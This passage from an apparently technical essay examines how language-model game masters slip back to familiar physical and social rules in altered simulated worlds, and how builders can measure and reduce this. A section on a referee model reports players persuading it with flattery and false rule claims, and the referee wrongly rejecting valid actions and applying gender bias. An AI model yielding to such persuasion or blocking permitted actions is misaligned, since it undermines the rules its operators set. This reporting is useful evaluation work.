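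Other models did much worse with altered laws than with the original ones. GPT-5.6 Luna fell from 90.0% to 40.0%, and Qwen3.7 Plus fell from 81.7% to 38.3%. A builder who chooses a cheaper narrator can't assume it will follow an unfamiliar rule as well as the best models do.

Research on conflicts between a prompt and a model's learned knowledge also shows strong models following the prompt. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, gave five models a false statement, such as the wrong director for a film, then asked about that fact. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the statement 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. These figures suggest that models don't simply ignore text that contradicts their training.

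Compliance fell when the conversation already contained the answer the model had given before seeing the false statement. Claude followed the statement 85.1% of the time in this condition, and GPT-5.5 84.0%. A narrator that has already reverted is in a similar position, because its memory contains an event statement it wrote that agrees with its training. The comparison isn't exact, since the narrator had the altered rule from the beginning, while these models saw the false statement only after answering.

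The models were also less likely to follow a false statement when it contradicted a well-known fact. In the same set-up, Llama 4 Maverick followed the false statement for 84.6% of the most obscure subjects but only 53.8% of the most popular ones. This suggests that models may struggle to follow the grain rule, because it contradicts the very familiar fact that grain in a barn doesn't vanish overnight.

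The wording of the question had an even larger effect. When Jeripity Venkata told the models to answer only from the document, they followed the document nearly every time. When told to use their own knowledge, they followed it between 6% and 71% of the time, depending on the model. This is another reason to remove requests for a plausible outcome from a game master's prompts.

In all these cases, the model only had to repeat a name or another fact from the prompt. A narrator has to work out what a rule implies, which seems to be much harder. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, give the example of asking where the Eiffel Tower would stand if Paris were in Italy. To answer, a model has to set aside the fact that Paris is in France while still using the fact that the tower is in Paris.

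They tested this with yes-or-no questions about causes, where guessing would give 50%. When the prompt stated something the models already believed, GPT-4o and the reasoning version of GPT-5 scored between 90% and 100%. When it added a new fact, they scored between 60% and 75%. When it contradicted the models' beliefs, accuracy fell to around 50%. Training GPT-4o on 160 examples of this kind of reasoning barely improved its accuracy on the contradictions.

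A score of 50% doesn't mean the models always reverted to familiar premises. If the stated and familiar premises gave opposite answers to every question, a model that always reverted would score 0%. Yamin and colleagues describe the answers as switching between the prompt and learned knowledge. Some of their questions may also be ambiguous. In one example, the prompt states that heavy rain makes deserts expand, and the question is whether heavy rain helps cactuses grow. The intended answer is presumably yes, because deserts have cactuses, but a sensible person might object that the rain would still rot their roots.

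Their distinction applies to the village. A narrator could correctly halve Ana's idle sacks and then have a lender accept stored grain as security for a six-month loan, because it applied the rule to the grain but not to the loan. Yamin and colleagues also found models following the prompt too blindly, which in the village could mean halving the firewood as well.

In *Behavioral Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Pei, Zhen and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether models follow stated physical rules. They asked 18 models about imaginary physics and report that none was perfect and that even some of the best fell back on real physics. This result deserves little weight. Their published example doubles the strength of gravity and asks whether an iron ball or a feather lands first in a vacuum. The two land together however strong gravity is, so a model that ignored the altered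 rule would still give the right answer. Another language model scored the answers, and an AI system led the study's design, analysis and drafting under human guidance.

Developers have released newer models since most of these tests, including successors to all three of Zhang's. In SciGame, the newer GPT-6 Astra was no better than GPT-5.5 at recovering an altered classical law from four observations, but both were good at using one they could see.

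A strong current model will probably follow a short, explicit physical rule when a turn clearly calls for it. It is more likely to revert to familiar physics when working out the rule's consequences, when tracking quantities the rule affects indirectly, and on turns that follow an earlier slip. A long simulation contains many such turns. None of these studies tested a narrator in a long simulation, so their percentages don't estimate how often a narrator would revert.

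### Social rules

The evidence about social rules is much thinner. It consists mainly of an argument about where models get their social knowledge, a few observations of agents, and one game master study that measured something else.

Vezhnevets and colleagues, who developed Concordia, base their argument on theories of social construction, which hold that roles, norms and institutions exist because people keep acting as though they do. Language models have learned these norms from human writing, so the norms become background knowledge for the simulated agents. If the culture behind the text has a particular bias, the agents will have it too. The developers see this reliance on human culture mostly as an advantage because it helps agents behave like people.

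They write about agents, but the same reasoning could apply to a narrator, which plays everyone in the village who isn't an agent, including the elder, the merchants and the onlookers. If familiar norms affect the narrator's writing, Ana and Tomas will encounter those norms in how their neighbours behave. This is a reasonable inference rather than a finding.

The agents' ethical objections in the worm-eating experiment show how familiar attitudes can enter a simulation. Vezhnevets and colleagues also warn against asking a model to play the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game about whether to cooperate with or betray a partner, because the model's training data includes many papers about it. Many researchers think that using a different story with the same incentives avoids this problem. A designer who changes a well-known social rule has a similar problem, because the model may recognise the situation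 and reproduce what usually happens in it.

Lombardi and Lenci (2025), in *Doing Things with Words*, studied the game master itself in 200 short Concordia simulations that tested theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and want. In a typical scene, one character asks another, "Can you open the window?" The handle is broken, and the researchers varied which of the two knew. The listener chose one of four responses. The game master then wrote an event statement and described how the event affected each character.

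These effects often fit the scene and the characters' actions poorly. Their highest average rating for fit was 2.11 on a scale from 1 to 5. GPT-4o-mini both produced and rated the effects, though two human experts checked its ratings. One cause of the poor fit was information lost between steps. In one scene, the game master's reasoning included what a character believed about his sister, but the event statement left it out, and the effects that followed didn't fit the situation.

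Lombardi and Lenci measured incoherence, which doesn't by itself show reversion, because an effect can contradict the scene without following any familiar rule. The model they used is also old and small. Their study is still relevant because it shows a social detail disappearing in the step where Concordia turns an action into an event. If the missing detail is that gifts create no claim in this village, how the narrator treats a gift will depend only on its training.

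In the grain village, a narrator's social habits might lead it to favour cooperation and have neighbours feed Mara when her grain runs out, although no agent decided to help her. It might have them call Tomas ungrateful for refusing to let her use his cart. It might also defer to authority and let the elder settle a quarrel that the rules give him no power to settle. None of the studies described here tested for these tendencies, so they are guesses about what to look for.

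Familiar ideas about ownership could cause the most serious errors, because they can also make the record of who holds the grain wrong. If Mara gives Tomas her sacks and the narrator describes him as looking after them for her, the game master may not record the transfer, and the code will then halve grain that should have survived.

Social reversions are also harder to identify than physical ones. Sixteen sacks in the morning is wrong, whatever else happened in the village. A neighbour who is cold to Tomas may be punishing his ingratitude, or he may dislike him for some other reason. Readers can rarely tell which from one scene, and familiar social rules are often only tendencies even in our world.

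That variety might make social rules easier to override. People everywhere agree that grain doesn't vanish overnight, but customs about gifts differ from place to place, so a model's expectations about gifts may be weaker. Jeripity Venkata tested a related idea by counting how often people had edited the Wikidata entries behind 450 facts, as a measure of how settled each fact was. Once the analysis accounted for popularity, the number of edits made no difference to how hard a fact was to override. Earlier work by Marjanović and colleagues, on facts that change or that people dispute, had found that such instability mattered more than popularity. Customs about gifts are probably closer to disputed facts than to the names of film directors, but neither study tested customs.

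## Measuring how often a narrator returns to familiar rules

Before any agent enters the world, builders can measure how often their game master reverts to familiar rules. They replace the agents with scripts that return fixed actions and work out the correct outcome of every action beforehand, so any departure from those outcomes comes from the game master. The reversion rate is the share of test turns that end in a reversion, counting only turns on which the altered and familiar rules give different outcomes.

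### Writing and running the probes

The prediction questions in Zhang's physics test are a good model for probes, because the altered rule and the real one give different answers to each. One question is how much longer a stone takes to fall from a tower twice as tall. It takes twice as long in the world where force equals mass times velocity, but about 1.4 times as long in ours.

For the grain village, the procedure could be:

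1. Load the game master with the rules, components and prompts of the planned simulation, and a record in which Mara has 20 sacks.
2. Feed in the scripted action. Mara gives Tomas 4 sacks and locks up the other 16. Two nights pass, and she counts what is left.
3. Run the same turn several times from the same starting point, because a narrator may follow the rule on one attempt and break it on the next.
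4. Sort each outcome into altered rule (4 sacks), familiar rule (16 sacks) or neither.

This probe's starting numbers let the builder tell a reversion from other mistakes. A narrator that halves the grain only once reports 8 sacks, and one that forgets the gift but halves correctly reports 5. If Mara had instead started with 16 sacks, given away 8 and waited one night, the familiar rule would leave 8 sacks, but so would forgetting the gift and halving all 16.

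Some answers will contain no number, such as "her store had dwindled". These belong in neither category and need a note, because avoiding numbers is a different problem from getting them wrong. If code does the halving, the same probes can still check whether the narrator records transfers properly and describes stored amounts correctly.

### What 12 reversions in 50 probes show

Suppose, with invented results, that 33 of 50 probes follow the altered rule, 12 follow the familiar rule and 5 follow neither. The reversion rate is 12/50, or 24%. Another 50 probes would probably give a slightly different figure, so the builder should report a range as well. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate one for a proportion:

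(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 0.24, *n* = 50 and *z* = 1.96, the 95% interval is about 14% to 37%. With no reversions in 50 probes, the interval still extends to 7%. Lowering the upper end to 1% takes about 380 probes without a reversion.

The formula assumes that the 50 results are independent. They may not be if they come from 10 scenes run five times each, because a narrator that reverts in one run of a scene is likely to revert in another. If all five runs of a scene nearly always agreed, the 50 results would give little more information than 10 independent ones, and the interval around 24% would widen to roughly 8% to 55%. Writing more scenes is therefore usually better than running the same ones more often.

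### Controls for ordinary error

A narrator may report 16 sacks because it failed to account for the two nights that passed, rather than because ordinary facts about grain influenced its answer. In text-game tests by Wang and colleagues, GPT-4 often missed changes that no action had caused.

Control probes from an unaltered world show how often the narrator makes ordinary mistakes. One control is a village where stored grain doesn't shrink overnight, which can reveal mistakes such as losing track of a gift. It can't reveal whether the narrator overlooks overnight changes, because "unchanged" is the correct answer there. A second control should therefore include a familiar event with the same arithmetic, such as a tax collector who takes half of every store each midnight. Mara's 16 sacks should again become 8 and then 4.

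Suppose the narrator reports 16 sacks in 4 of 50 tax probes. Its rate of overlooking changes is then 8%, and the altered rule adds another 16 percentage points. A method that combines the two Wilson intervals gives a 95% interval for that difference of about 1 to 30 points. With 200 probes of each kind and the same percentages, the interval would narrow to about 9 to 23 points. Fifty probes are enough to show that a narrator is unreliable, but they give only a rough estimate of how much its prior contributes to the errors.

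### Scoring amounts, and varying the size of the change

Suppose Mara finds 14 sacks in 4 of the 5 outcomes classed as "neither". A reviewer who checks only whether idle grain shrinks would count these as correct and report that the narrator followed the rule 74% of the time instead of 66%. All the numerical errors in Zhang's Decay World were of this kind.

It isn't clear whether 14 sacks counts as a reversion. Mice and damp ruin a little of any real grain store, so the narrator may have replaced the village's rule with ordinary spoilage. If the builder counts spoilage as a familiar outcome, the reversion rate rises from 24% to 32%. Either choice is defensible, but the builder has to choose before seeing the results.

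The builder should also vary how much the rule differs from ours. For example, 200 idle sacks could become 190, 100 or 10 overnight in three versions of the village. The starting stock needs to be large because a 5% loss from 16 sacks would be less than one sack. If the narrator reverts more often as the loss grows, its prior is probably responsible. If the rate stays the same, poor record-keeping is more likely. However, a larger loss may also make the rule harder to overlook, which would hide some of the prior's effect.

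### From one turn to a long run

The reversion rate covers only turns on which the familiar rules and the counterfactual rules lead to different outcomes. If one turn in six is like this, a reversion rate of 24% means that about 4% of all turns end in a reversion. If each turn independently has a 4% chance of reversion, the probability that a 30-turn run has none is 0.96³⁰, or about 29%.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges this formula to find how many steps a run can last before its chance of being error-free falls to *s*. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, the answer is ln(*s*)/ln(*p*). With a 96% chance of success per turn, the chance of an error-free run falls to one half after 17 turns. A 90% chance of an error-free 30-turn run requires a reversion probability of about 0.35% per turn.

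The independence assumption probably doesn't hold, however. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. Each turn, they gave the models a new word and asked for the running total of the numbers. The models had all the information they needed, and most got the first step right almost every time. But when they answered without reasoning first, even the best model in the first group tested fell below a 50% chance of a perfect record within 15 turns.

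To find out why, they replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones containing a chosen share of errors. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone caused some of the decline. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose. Larger models had the same problem, but earlier mistakes did not affect models that reasoned before answering.

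A builder can use the same design to look for drift. They save the game master's state at turn 100 of a scripted run and test copies of it, so that the probes don't affect the run. One copy has a fully correct record, and another has a record in which grain wrongly survived on a chosen share of nights. Comparing the correct copy's results with results from the same probes at turn 1 shows the effect of length, and comparing the two copies' results shows the effect of earlier reversions.

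The invented narrator from earlier reverts on 5% of nights after a correct night and on 50% after a reversion, for a long-run average of about 9%. If nights were independent at that average, a run of 30 nights would have about a 6% chance of containing no reversions. The actual chance is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%, because a narrator that has not yet reverted faces only the 5% risk each night. Assuming independence therefore underestimates the number of runs without reversions here, and also how long the narrator stays with familiar physics once it reverts.

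These results may not apply to a narrator. Adding numbers involves no familiar rule that contradicts the instructions, and narrators that reason before answering may drift less. The difficulty of each step also matters. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), a counter that the model wrote out and increased by one each turn stayed reliable where Sinha and colleagues' running total had failed. So late probes should use the same kinds of turns as the planned simulation, including the difficult ones.

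### A probe for gifts

Testing the social rule requires a different design, because a single scene rarely shows which rule the narrator followed. Suppose the narrator plays a miller who receives 6 sacks from Mara. A week later she asks to borrow his mule. If he agrees, he may feel indebted or just be generous.

The builder can run the scene in two versions that differ only in whether Mara or Tomas gave the miller the grain. The miller is equally well off in both, but he could feel indebted to Mara only if the grain came from her. Gifts create no claim in this village, so he should lend her the mule equally often in both versions. Suppose he lends it in 31 of 40 runs after Mara's gift and 18 of 40 after Tomas's. The difference is about 33 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 11 to 50, which suggests that the narrator makes him feel indebted to her.

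The same two versions should also be run in a village with ordinary customs. If the giver makes no difference there either, the scene can't detect indebtedness, and an equal result in the altered village is little evidence that the narrator kept to the altered customs.

The narrator's wording is a second source of evidence. If the miller agrees to lend Mara the mule "after all she had done for him", the narrator has used the familiar rule, even if the miller would have lent it anyway. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) describes systems that keep commitments and relationships in a compact record, separate from the dialogue, so that researchers can log and replay changes. In such a system, code could flag any new entry in which the miller owes Mara a favour. But the narrator could leave the debt out of the record and write it into the miller's speech, so somebody has to read the scenes as well.

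### When the scorer shares the narrator's prior

Reading hundreds of scenes takes time, so builders often ask another language model to score them. But that model has learned from much the same text as the narrator, so it may accept 16 sacks because nothing seems wrong, or mark 8 sacks as a mistake.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested this problem in question answering. They gave 13 model judges an answer key and asked whether candidate answers matched it, but sometimes replaced the correct answer in the key with a false one. The judges only had to compare two texts, yet they were less accurate when the key was false, particularly when they should have accepted a candidate that matched it. On science questions with randomly chosen false answers, GPT-4o's accuracy dropped from 98.5% to 49.8%, while GPT-5's dropped by 2.3 points.

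Several results suggest that the judges' own knowledge caused the drop. It almost disappeared when the judge believed the replacement answer. More plausible false answers did less damage than random ones, and facts that never change caused more trouble than facts that change quickly. The fact that grain survives the night in a barn is very stable.

Better instructions helped only a little. On the science questions, a more direct prompt reduced GPT-4o's gap from 48.7 points to 34.1, but asking for step-by-step reasoning increased it to 66.2. Lee and colleagues tested only question answering, so their percentages don't predict how a judge would score a village.

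Judges also make this mistake with longer answers. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) describes a model that correctly reported a passage's home remedies for toothache, which included sandpaper and motor oil. GPT-4o marked the answer wrong because the advice was dangerous. Across 50 examples, GPT-4o's agreement with human scorers was 0.79 on Cohen's kappa, compared with 0.90 between the humans. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

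Their study also found that conflict with the models' knowledge did little harm when the models only had to copy a sentence from the text. For the grain probes, it may therefore be safer for the builder to ask the scoring model how many sacks Mara finds, without mentioning the rule or the correct answer, and use code to compare the number with the expected one.

Feelings of debt are harder to extract, so a judge may have to make a decision. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, explain how to correct the resulting rate for the judge's errors. People first label a sample of scenes, which shows how often the judge catches real reversions (its sensitivity) and how often it correctly clears other scenes (its specificity). The corrected rate is then:

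(flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge flags 24% of scenes as reversions, and that it catches 60% of real reversions and wrongly flags 5% of other scenes. The corrected rate is (0.24 − 0.05)/(0.60 − 0.05), or about 35%. A judge that shares the narrator's prior could easily miss this many reversions, and the uncorrected rate would then understate how often the narrator reverts.

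In one of the paper's examples, the correction needs about 200 human-labelled cases to give a range narrower than 10 percentage points, however many other cases the model scores. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also warns that small samples make the corrected figures unstable and that checking a poor judge doesn't make it a good one. The labelled scenes should come from the altered village, because a judge may be much more accurate about ordinary scenes.

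### Two judges and a human audit

Zhang used a Claude model and a GPT model as judges, and each scored every answer separately. If they disagreed on more than 25% of the answers for a world, a person reviewed every disputed case. Zhang chose 25% to allow for random disagreement on borderline answers while still catching systematic differences. The judges disagreed on more than 25% of the answers in all three worlds.

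The audits also showed which judge had been right about the disputed cases in the first audited round for each world:

| World | Disputed cases | Claude judge right | GPT judge right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aristotelian mechanics | 17 | 3 | 14 |
| F = mv | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| Decay World | 18 | 12 | 6 |

The judge that did better on Aristotelian mechanics did worse on the other two worlds. The numbers are small, but they are a strong reason not to assume that a judge that works in one world will work in another.

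The audit covers only cases where the judges disagree, but two judges with the same prior may agree on the same wrong answer. For example, both could accept a scene where the miller repays Mara because repayment seems natural. A builder should also have people check a random sample of the cases where the judges agree. The judges in Zhang's test came from the same model families as two of the three models they scored, so they may also have favoured their own family's answers.

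### Word bans and self-reviews

Zhang's ban on modern physics terms missed modern ideas expressed in other words, such as Claude's "heavier per equal volume" for density. In the village, a ban on "owe" and "debt" would miss a miller who "had not forgotten the sacks she brought him". It would also flag a villager who says nobody owes anything for a gift, even though that is what the altered rule requires.

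The GPT judge made mistakes even when checking for banned words. In Decay World, which had more than 20 of them, 16 of the judge's 18 disputed verdicts were faulty. It sometimes quoted banned words that the answer didn't contain, but more often it objected to words in the answer that weren't on the list. A text search for the listed words and their variants would avoid both mistakes, though it still wouldn't find familiar ideas expressed in other words. Word bans are therefore useful for finding scenes to read, but not for calculating a reversion rate.

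Asking the narrator to check its own work is worse. The self-reviews in Zhang's test missed earlier errors in 67% to 83% of the trials that contained any, depending on the world. This share was lowest in the hardest world, but there were too few trials to show that models detect more errors on harder tasks. Zhang suggests that a model that didn't detect an error when making it may be no better able to detect it later.

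### Scoring the record without the story

Human reviewers can also err, because a well-written story can make a wrong outcome look reasonable. Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026) call this the fluency fallacy in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*. They define it as failing to tell simulated agents' valid decisions from invalid ones when the agents give fluent reasons for them.

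The problem could affect much of the field. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) cites a review in which 22 of 35 papers on social simulation with language models used believability as their main test. Readable dialogue can hide a lack of understanding. In the negotiations studied in *Mind or Message?* (2026), agents correctly predicted their partner's stated beliefs 72.5% of the time, but those stated beliefs were correct only 51.2% of the time.

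Taillandier and colleagues propose that reviewers score records of what changed, such as transfers, positions and votes, with the prose removed. They also propose an index of the fallacy. Reviewers rate how plausible each decision seems, and the index is 1 minus the share of the time that a randomly chosen valid decision gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen invalid one. It is 0 if reviewers always rate valid decisions higher, about 0.5 if they do no better than chance, and above 0.5 if invalid decisions tend to seem more plausible. A counterfactual village might well score above 0.5, since the invalid outcomes are the ones that resemble ordinary life.

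They have not tested either proposal, and their paper is a review that reports no new data and presents its measures as ideas for future experiments. It is also about people judging agents' decisions, so applying it to a narrator's event statements is an extrapolation. A builder could run a small test by giving one group of reviewers the prose from the 50 grain probes and another group only the stock records from before and after each probe. If the second group finds more of the 12 reversions, removing the prose has helped.

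Records can't replace the prose, because the narrator may tell Mara a different number from the one in the record. The builder should score the record and the prose separately, then count how often they disagree. For the gift rule, the record may show only whether the miller lent his mule and miss a return to familiar rules in the reason he gives.

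## Reducing a narrator's return to familiar rules

After using probes to measure how often the narrator reverts to familiar rules, the builder can make one change at a time and rerun the same probes. Changes that take a decision away from the narrator should come first, because they remove any chance of it reverting on that decision. Better prompts, new names and a referee only make the right answer more likely. Training a model comes last because it costs the most.

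### Compute the altered quantity in code

If code halves idle grain at midnight, the narrator only has to describe the resulting number. This removes the kind of numerical error that Zhang found in Decay World.

*Codified Finite-state Machines for Role-playing* (2026) tested a similar idea on fictional characters. A language model turned each character's profile into a list of possible states and wrote a function to choose the next one. Across more than 5,000 scenes with 83 characters, this produced more consistent behaviour than prompting did. But the scenes came from established plots, so the test doesn't cover worlds whose rules contradict the model's training. The function also relies on a language model to answer yes-or-no questions about the scene. In the village, the model might have to judge whether Ana's sacks changed hands today, and a wrong answer would make the code halve the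 wrong sacks.

Code can even enforce the familiar rule if a language model is free to extend the code. *Creating Hybrid Interactive Narrative Systems with LLM* (Clerc, Lourdeaux and colleagues, 2026) describes a story platform that treats a player's typed command as a proposal and looks for a matching operation, which lists the facts that must hold beforehand and the facts it changes. If nothing matches, a language model writes a new operation, including its effects. Suppose Ana seals her sacks with wax. The model might write an operation under which sealed grain keeps until spring, and the program would then apply it every night without error. To prevent this, the builder can let new operations change who holds the grain or where it is, but not how much there is.

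Programming and testing take the most time, since the halving needs no model calls. If the record is right but agents still act on the wrong amount, the remedy has failed somewhere between the record and the narrator's prose. For example, if Ana has 8 sacks on record but promises Tomas 12, the builder should read what the narrator told her.

### Separate the ruling from the prose

A description can contain the correct number and still imply the familiar rule. Suppose Ana locks 16 sacks in the granary at dusk and nobody touches them. The next morning's turn might look like this:

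| Set-up | Recorded stock at dawn | What Ana reads |
|---|---|---|
| The narrator decides everything | 16 sacks | "The granary kept the harvest safe. All 16 sacks are there." |
| Code halves the grain and the narrator describes it | 8 sacks | "The granary kept the harvest safe. Ana counts 8 sacks." |
| Code halves the grain, and a check compares the prose with the ruling | 8 sacks | "Ana counts 8 sacks, half of what she locked in." |

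The second version would pass a check that only compared numbers. But Ana could reasonably conclude from it that granaries protect grain and that somebody stole the other 8 sacks. Huang and colleagues' system would also miss this problem, because it validates changes to the record but not the prose.

To close the gap, the builder can split the narrator's work into three calls. The first decides which rule applies, quotes it and states the result. Here, the sacks did not change hands and idle grain halves overnight, so 16 sacks become 8. If code calculates the amount, this call only has to supply the facts the code needs. The second call writes the description. The third gets the description but not the ruling, and answers a narrow question, such as whether all, some or none of the stored grain survived the night. If the answer is "all", code detects the conflict with the ruling and requests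 a new description.

*ConWriter* (2026) uses a related method for long stories. For each scene, a model lists what must already be true, what must change and what must not change. The system gives this list to the writing model as instructions, then checks the finished scene against it. This method is weak in an altered world because a model writes the list. If the model lists 16 sacks in the granary at dawn, the scene will show the familiar outcome and still pass the check. Entries about the altered rule should therefore come from code or the rule document.

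Splitting the work doesn't guarantee a more consistent story. *When Stories Evolve* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 system designs across 12 models and 6,048 stories. In half of the designs, a separate call decided the consequences of the characters' actions, and the narrator wrote from its plan. Adding structure made some stories richer, but it did not reliably prevent contradictions and sometimes made runs end early. In these designs, only the narrator's text could establish facts, so if the narrator departed from the plan, the story continued from what the narrator had written. In the village, the ruling should take priority over the prose. Whether that would make splitting more effective is untested for altered worlds.

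The check also has to distinguish events from beliefs. *Enforcing Narrative Reliability and Epistemic Pacing in LLM-Driven Detective Games* (2026), which has characters who are meant to lie, counted violations of the game's authored facts and logic as errors, but not every false statement by a character. Similarly, a villager may insist that stored grain keeps, as long as the amount in storage still halves.

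This remedy takes at least three model calls per event instead of one, and more when the check rejects a description. The builder should limit rewrites and, if none passes, use a fixed sentence such as "Ana finds 8 sacks." Code can confirm that the quoted rule appears word for word in the rule document. But if the first call quotes the grain rule and still leaves Ana with 16 sacks, splitting the work has not solved the problem. The builder should also read a sample of the descriptions that passed, because the check may miss familiar ideas too.

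### Restate the rule with worked transitions

For decisions that code can't make, the builder can put a short copy of the rule near the end of every prompt, followed by a few examples:

- 20 idle sacks of grain at dusk become 10 at dawn.
- 20 sacks that a neighbour handed over that afternoon remain 20.
- 6 idle sacks of flour become 3.
- 20 idle bundles of firewood remain 20.

The second and fourth examples show where the halving stops.

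*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase et al., 2026) tested reminders in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each. Four models played students with ADHD, and other model calls rated how far each student drifted from the assigned symptoms. Repeating the full student description reduced drift by 35–38%, compared with 22–27% for a general reminder to stay in character. Reminding the model only when drift appeared was no better than reminding it on a fixed schedule.

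A specific correction worked much better, reducing drift by 87%. A separate model compared the student's recent behaviour with the target, symptom by symptom, and wrote two to four sentences about what to change. However, this model was given ratings on the same symptom scale that Leins and colleagues used to measure drift, which gave it an advantage over the other reminders. None of the methods eliminated drift.

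In the village, the equivalent would be a message that half of the grain had gone, although the granary kept the harvest safe in the last description. The builder should also correct the faulty event statement in memory, since a later prompt might otherwise contain both the mistake and the correction.

Reminders can work quickly. In an example from *Drift No More?* (2025), a small model exceeded a word limit on its second and third turns as conflicting style instructions accumulated. After a reminder on the fourth turn, it complied again. But this is one four-turn example, and counting words is simpler than working out the consequences of an unfamiliar rule.

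Evidence from longer stories is less encouraging. Ma and colleagues gave their narrators the current facts and plot rules on every turn, but many games still ended with a fact conflict. The prompt also told the narrator to make advancing the plot its highest priority, which may have caused some of the conflicts. A builder who restates the grain rule should remove instructions that compete with it.

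The value of worked transitions is even less certain. *InfiniteWorld* (2026) tested whether models could identify the physical law in simulated scenes. Qwen3.8-27B was much more accurate on altered scenes when it was shown frames from them than when it had only text, but it still did far better on scenes with Earth's physics. The frames strengthened some other models' preference for the Earth-normal answer. These models had to infer the law, while a narrator would have both the law and the examples. Worked transitions remain untested in long narrated runs of altered worlds.

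The extra text uses few tokens per call, but they add up over thousands of turns. The narrator may also copy the examples instead of applying the rule. If it reports 10 sacks at dawn whether Ana stored 20 or 14, it has copied the number. To detect this, the probes should use amounts and situations that don't appear in the examples.

### Rename familiar objects

The word "grain" is associated with barns, harvests and savings for winter. A builder could call the grain "veth" and the granary a "hold", hoping the narrator will then rely more on the written rules.

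Chen and colleagues propose that a story set in the world of a published play may contradict itself more often once it departs from the plot the model remembers, an effect they call prior-canon interference. Changing the names might help by making such a plot harder for the model to recognise.

But a new name may not hide much about what a thing is. Zhang's bans on physics terms did not keep Newtonian ideas out of the answers. In *InfiniteWorld*, Qwen3.8-27B kept choosing the Earth-normal answer when that answer changed position in the list, so the preference depended on the answer's meaning. If villagers harvest veth, mill it and bake it into bread, the narrator will probably treat it as grain. But a description without those details gives the narrator no information about what anyone can do with veth.

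Renaming can also interfere with the experiment. The village is meant to show whether agents copy human institutions, and agents that don't recognise veth as grain may be less likely to set up a grain market. The researcher could then mistake an effect of the new word for an effect of the altered rule. The researcher could avoid this by using the invented names only in the narrator's prompts and having a program restore the ordinary words before the agents read anything. The comparison village would need the same setup.

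Renaming is untested for narrators in altered worlds, but it is easy to try. The builder can run the same probes with the original names and the new ones, and drop the new ones if the reversion rate stays the same. If the narrator describes golden fields of veth, that is another sign that the old associations have survived.

### Have a separate model referee events

Berlaimont, Vanwichelen and colleagues (2026), in *CriticaLLM*, built an automated game master for a simplified Dungeons & Dragons. Before the game master model receives a player's action, a separate call to a judge model checks it against the rules, the story and the current game state. The judge either passes the action on or rejects it with a reason.

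Nine experienced players tried the system, and all of them had at least one action rejected. Six considered the rejections mostly legitimate, but six also found the checks easy or fairly easy to bypass. Berlaimont and colleagues then tried eleven kinds of persuasion on the judge, such as flattery and false claims about the rules. The judge still usually rejected the forbidden action, though Llama 3.3 allowed it much more often than Gemma 2 did.

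The judge applied its own expectations to the game. It rejected an arrow shot at a ghost because ghosts aren't physical beings. It also stopped a female character from exploring alone but let a male character do so. In the village, a referee might similarly reject an even swap of grain as pointless or insist that Tomas return a favour.

CriticaLLM's judge reviews what players attempt, but the village also needs a check on what happens as a result. The auditor in Ma and colleagues' test did review events, and a second pass rechecked every conflict before ending a game. Human experts examined 100 final results for one narrator and disputed only four, all borderline. But the stories were based on film plots. The grain rule would be a harder test because the auditor itself would be biased towards the familiar, wrong outcome.

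Even a fairly accurate referee can reject more correct events than reversions. Suppose 40 of 1,000 turns contain a reversion, and the referee catches 60% of reversions but rejects 5% of correct events. It will reject 24 reversions and 48 correct events. If every replacement event is correct, 16 reversions remain, and the chance that a 30-turn run has none rises from about 29% to 62%. However, two-thirds of the rejections are mistakes, and each mistake requires another model call. A second pass could prevent some of them.

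A referee that shares the narrator's prior could make the problem worse. If it rejects 8 sacks as an error, the system will keep requesting new events until the narrator produces 16. Before using a referee, the builder should show it equal numbers of correct and reverted events. If it rejects the correct ones more often, it is enforcing the familiar rule. Using a referee to check events is untested in altered worlds.

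In Ma and colleagues' *Iron Man* world, a human narrator completed 100 turns without a conflict, while the best model lasted 73. This was one person in one story, but it shows that the task is possible over a short run.

### Train the simulator

A builder could train a model to predict the world's next state instead of correcting a general-purpose model. Wu and colleagues did this for ordinary text games with a method they call RLVR-World. They first fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on correct worked answers from a larger model. They then used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model makes several predictions, a program compares each one with the true next state, and training makes the correct ones more likely.

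| Stage | Correct when the state stays the same | Correct when the state changes |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 12.0% | 0.1% |
| After fine-tuning | 38.9% | 24.2% |
| After reinforcement learning | 73.6% | 33.1% |

Reinforcement learning added 34.7 percentage points on unchanged states but only 8.9 on changed ones. Changes are harder to predict because the model has to find every affected object and give its new properties. The fine-tuning examples also came only from turns where something changed, so the model probably had more left to learn about turns where nothing did. On changed states, the model still trails GPT-4, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the base model's limited capacity.

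The state stayed the same in over 85% of the available training turns. Wu and colleagues removed many of these turns because including more of them improved accuracy on unchanged states but reduced it on changed ones. They also tried giving partial credit for predictions that were nearly right. This raised accuracy on unchanged states to 83.7%, but accuracy on changed states reached only 33.8%, so all-or-nothing scoring was probably not the main obstacle.

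Overall accuracy rose from 32.9% to 57.0%, mostly because the model got better at turns where nothing changed. This matters for the grain village, where a narrator that reverts to familiar rules reports no change in idle grain. A builder who looked only at overall accuracy could choose a model that is more likely to make this error and report 16 sacks.

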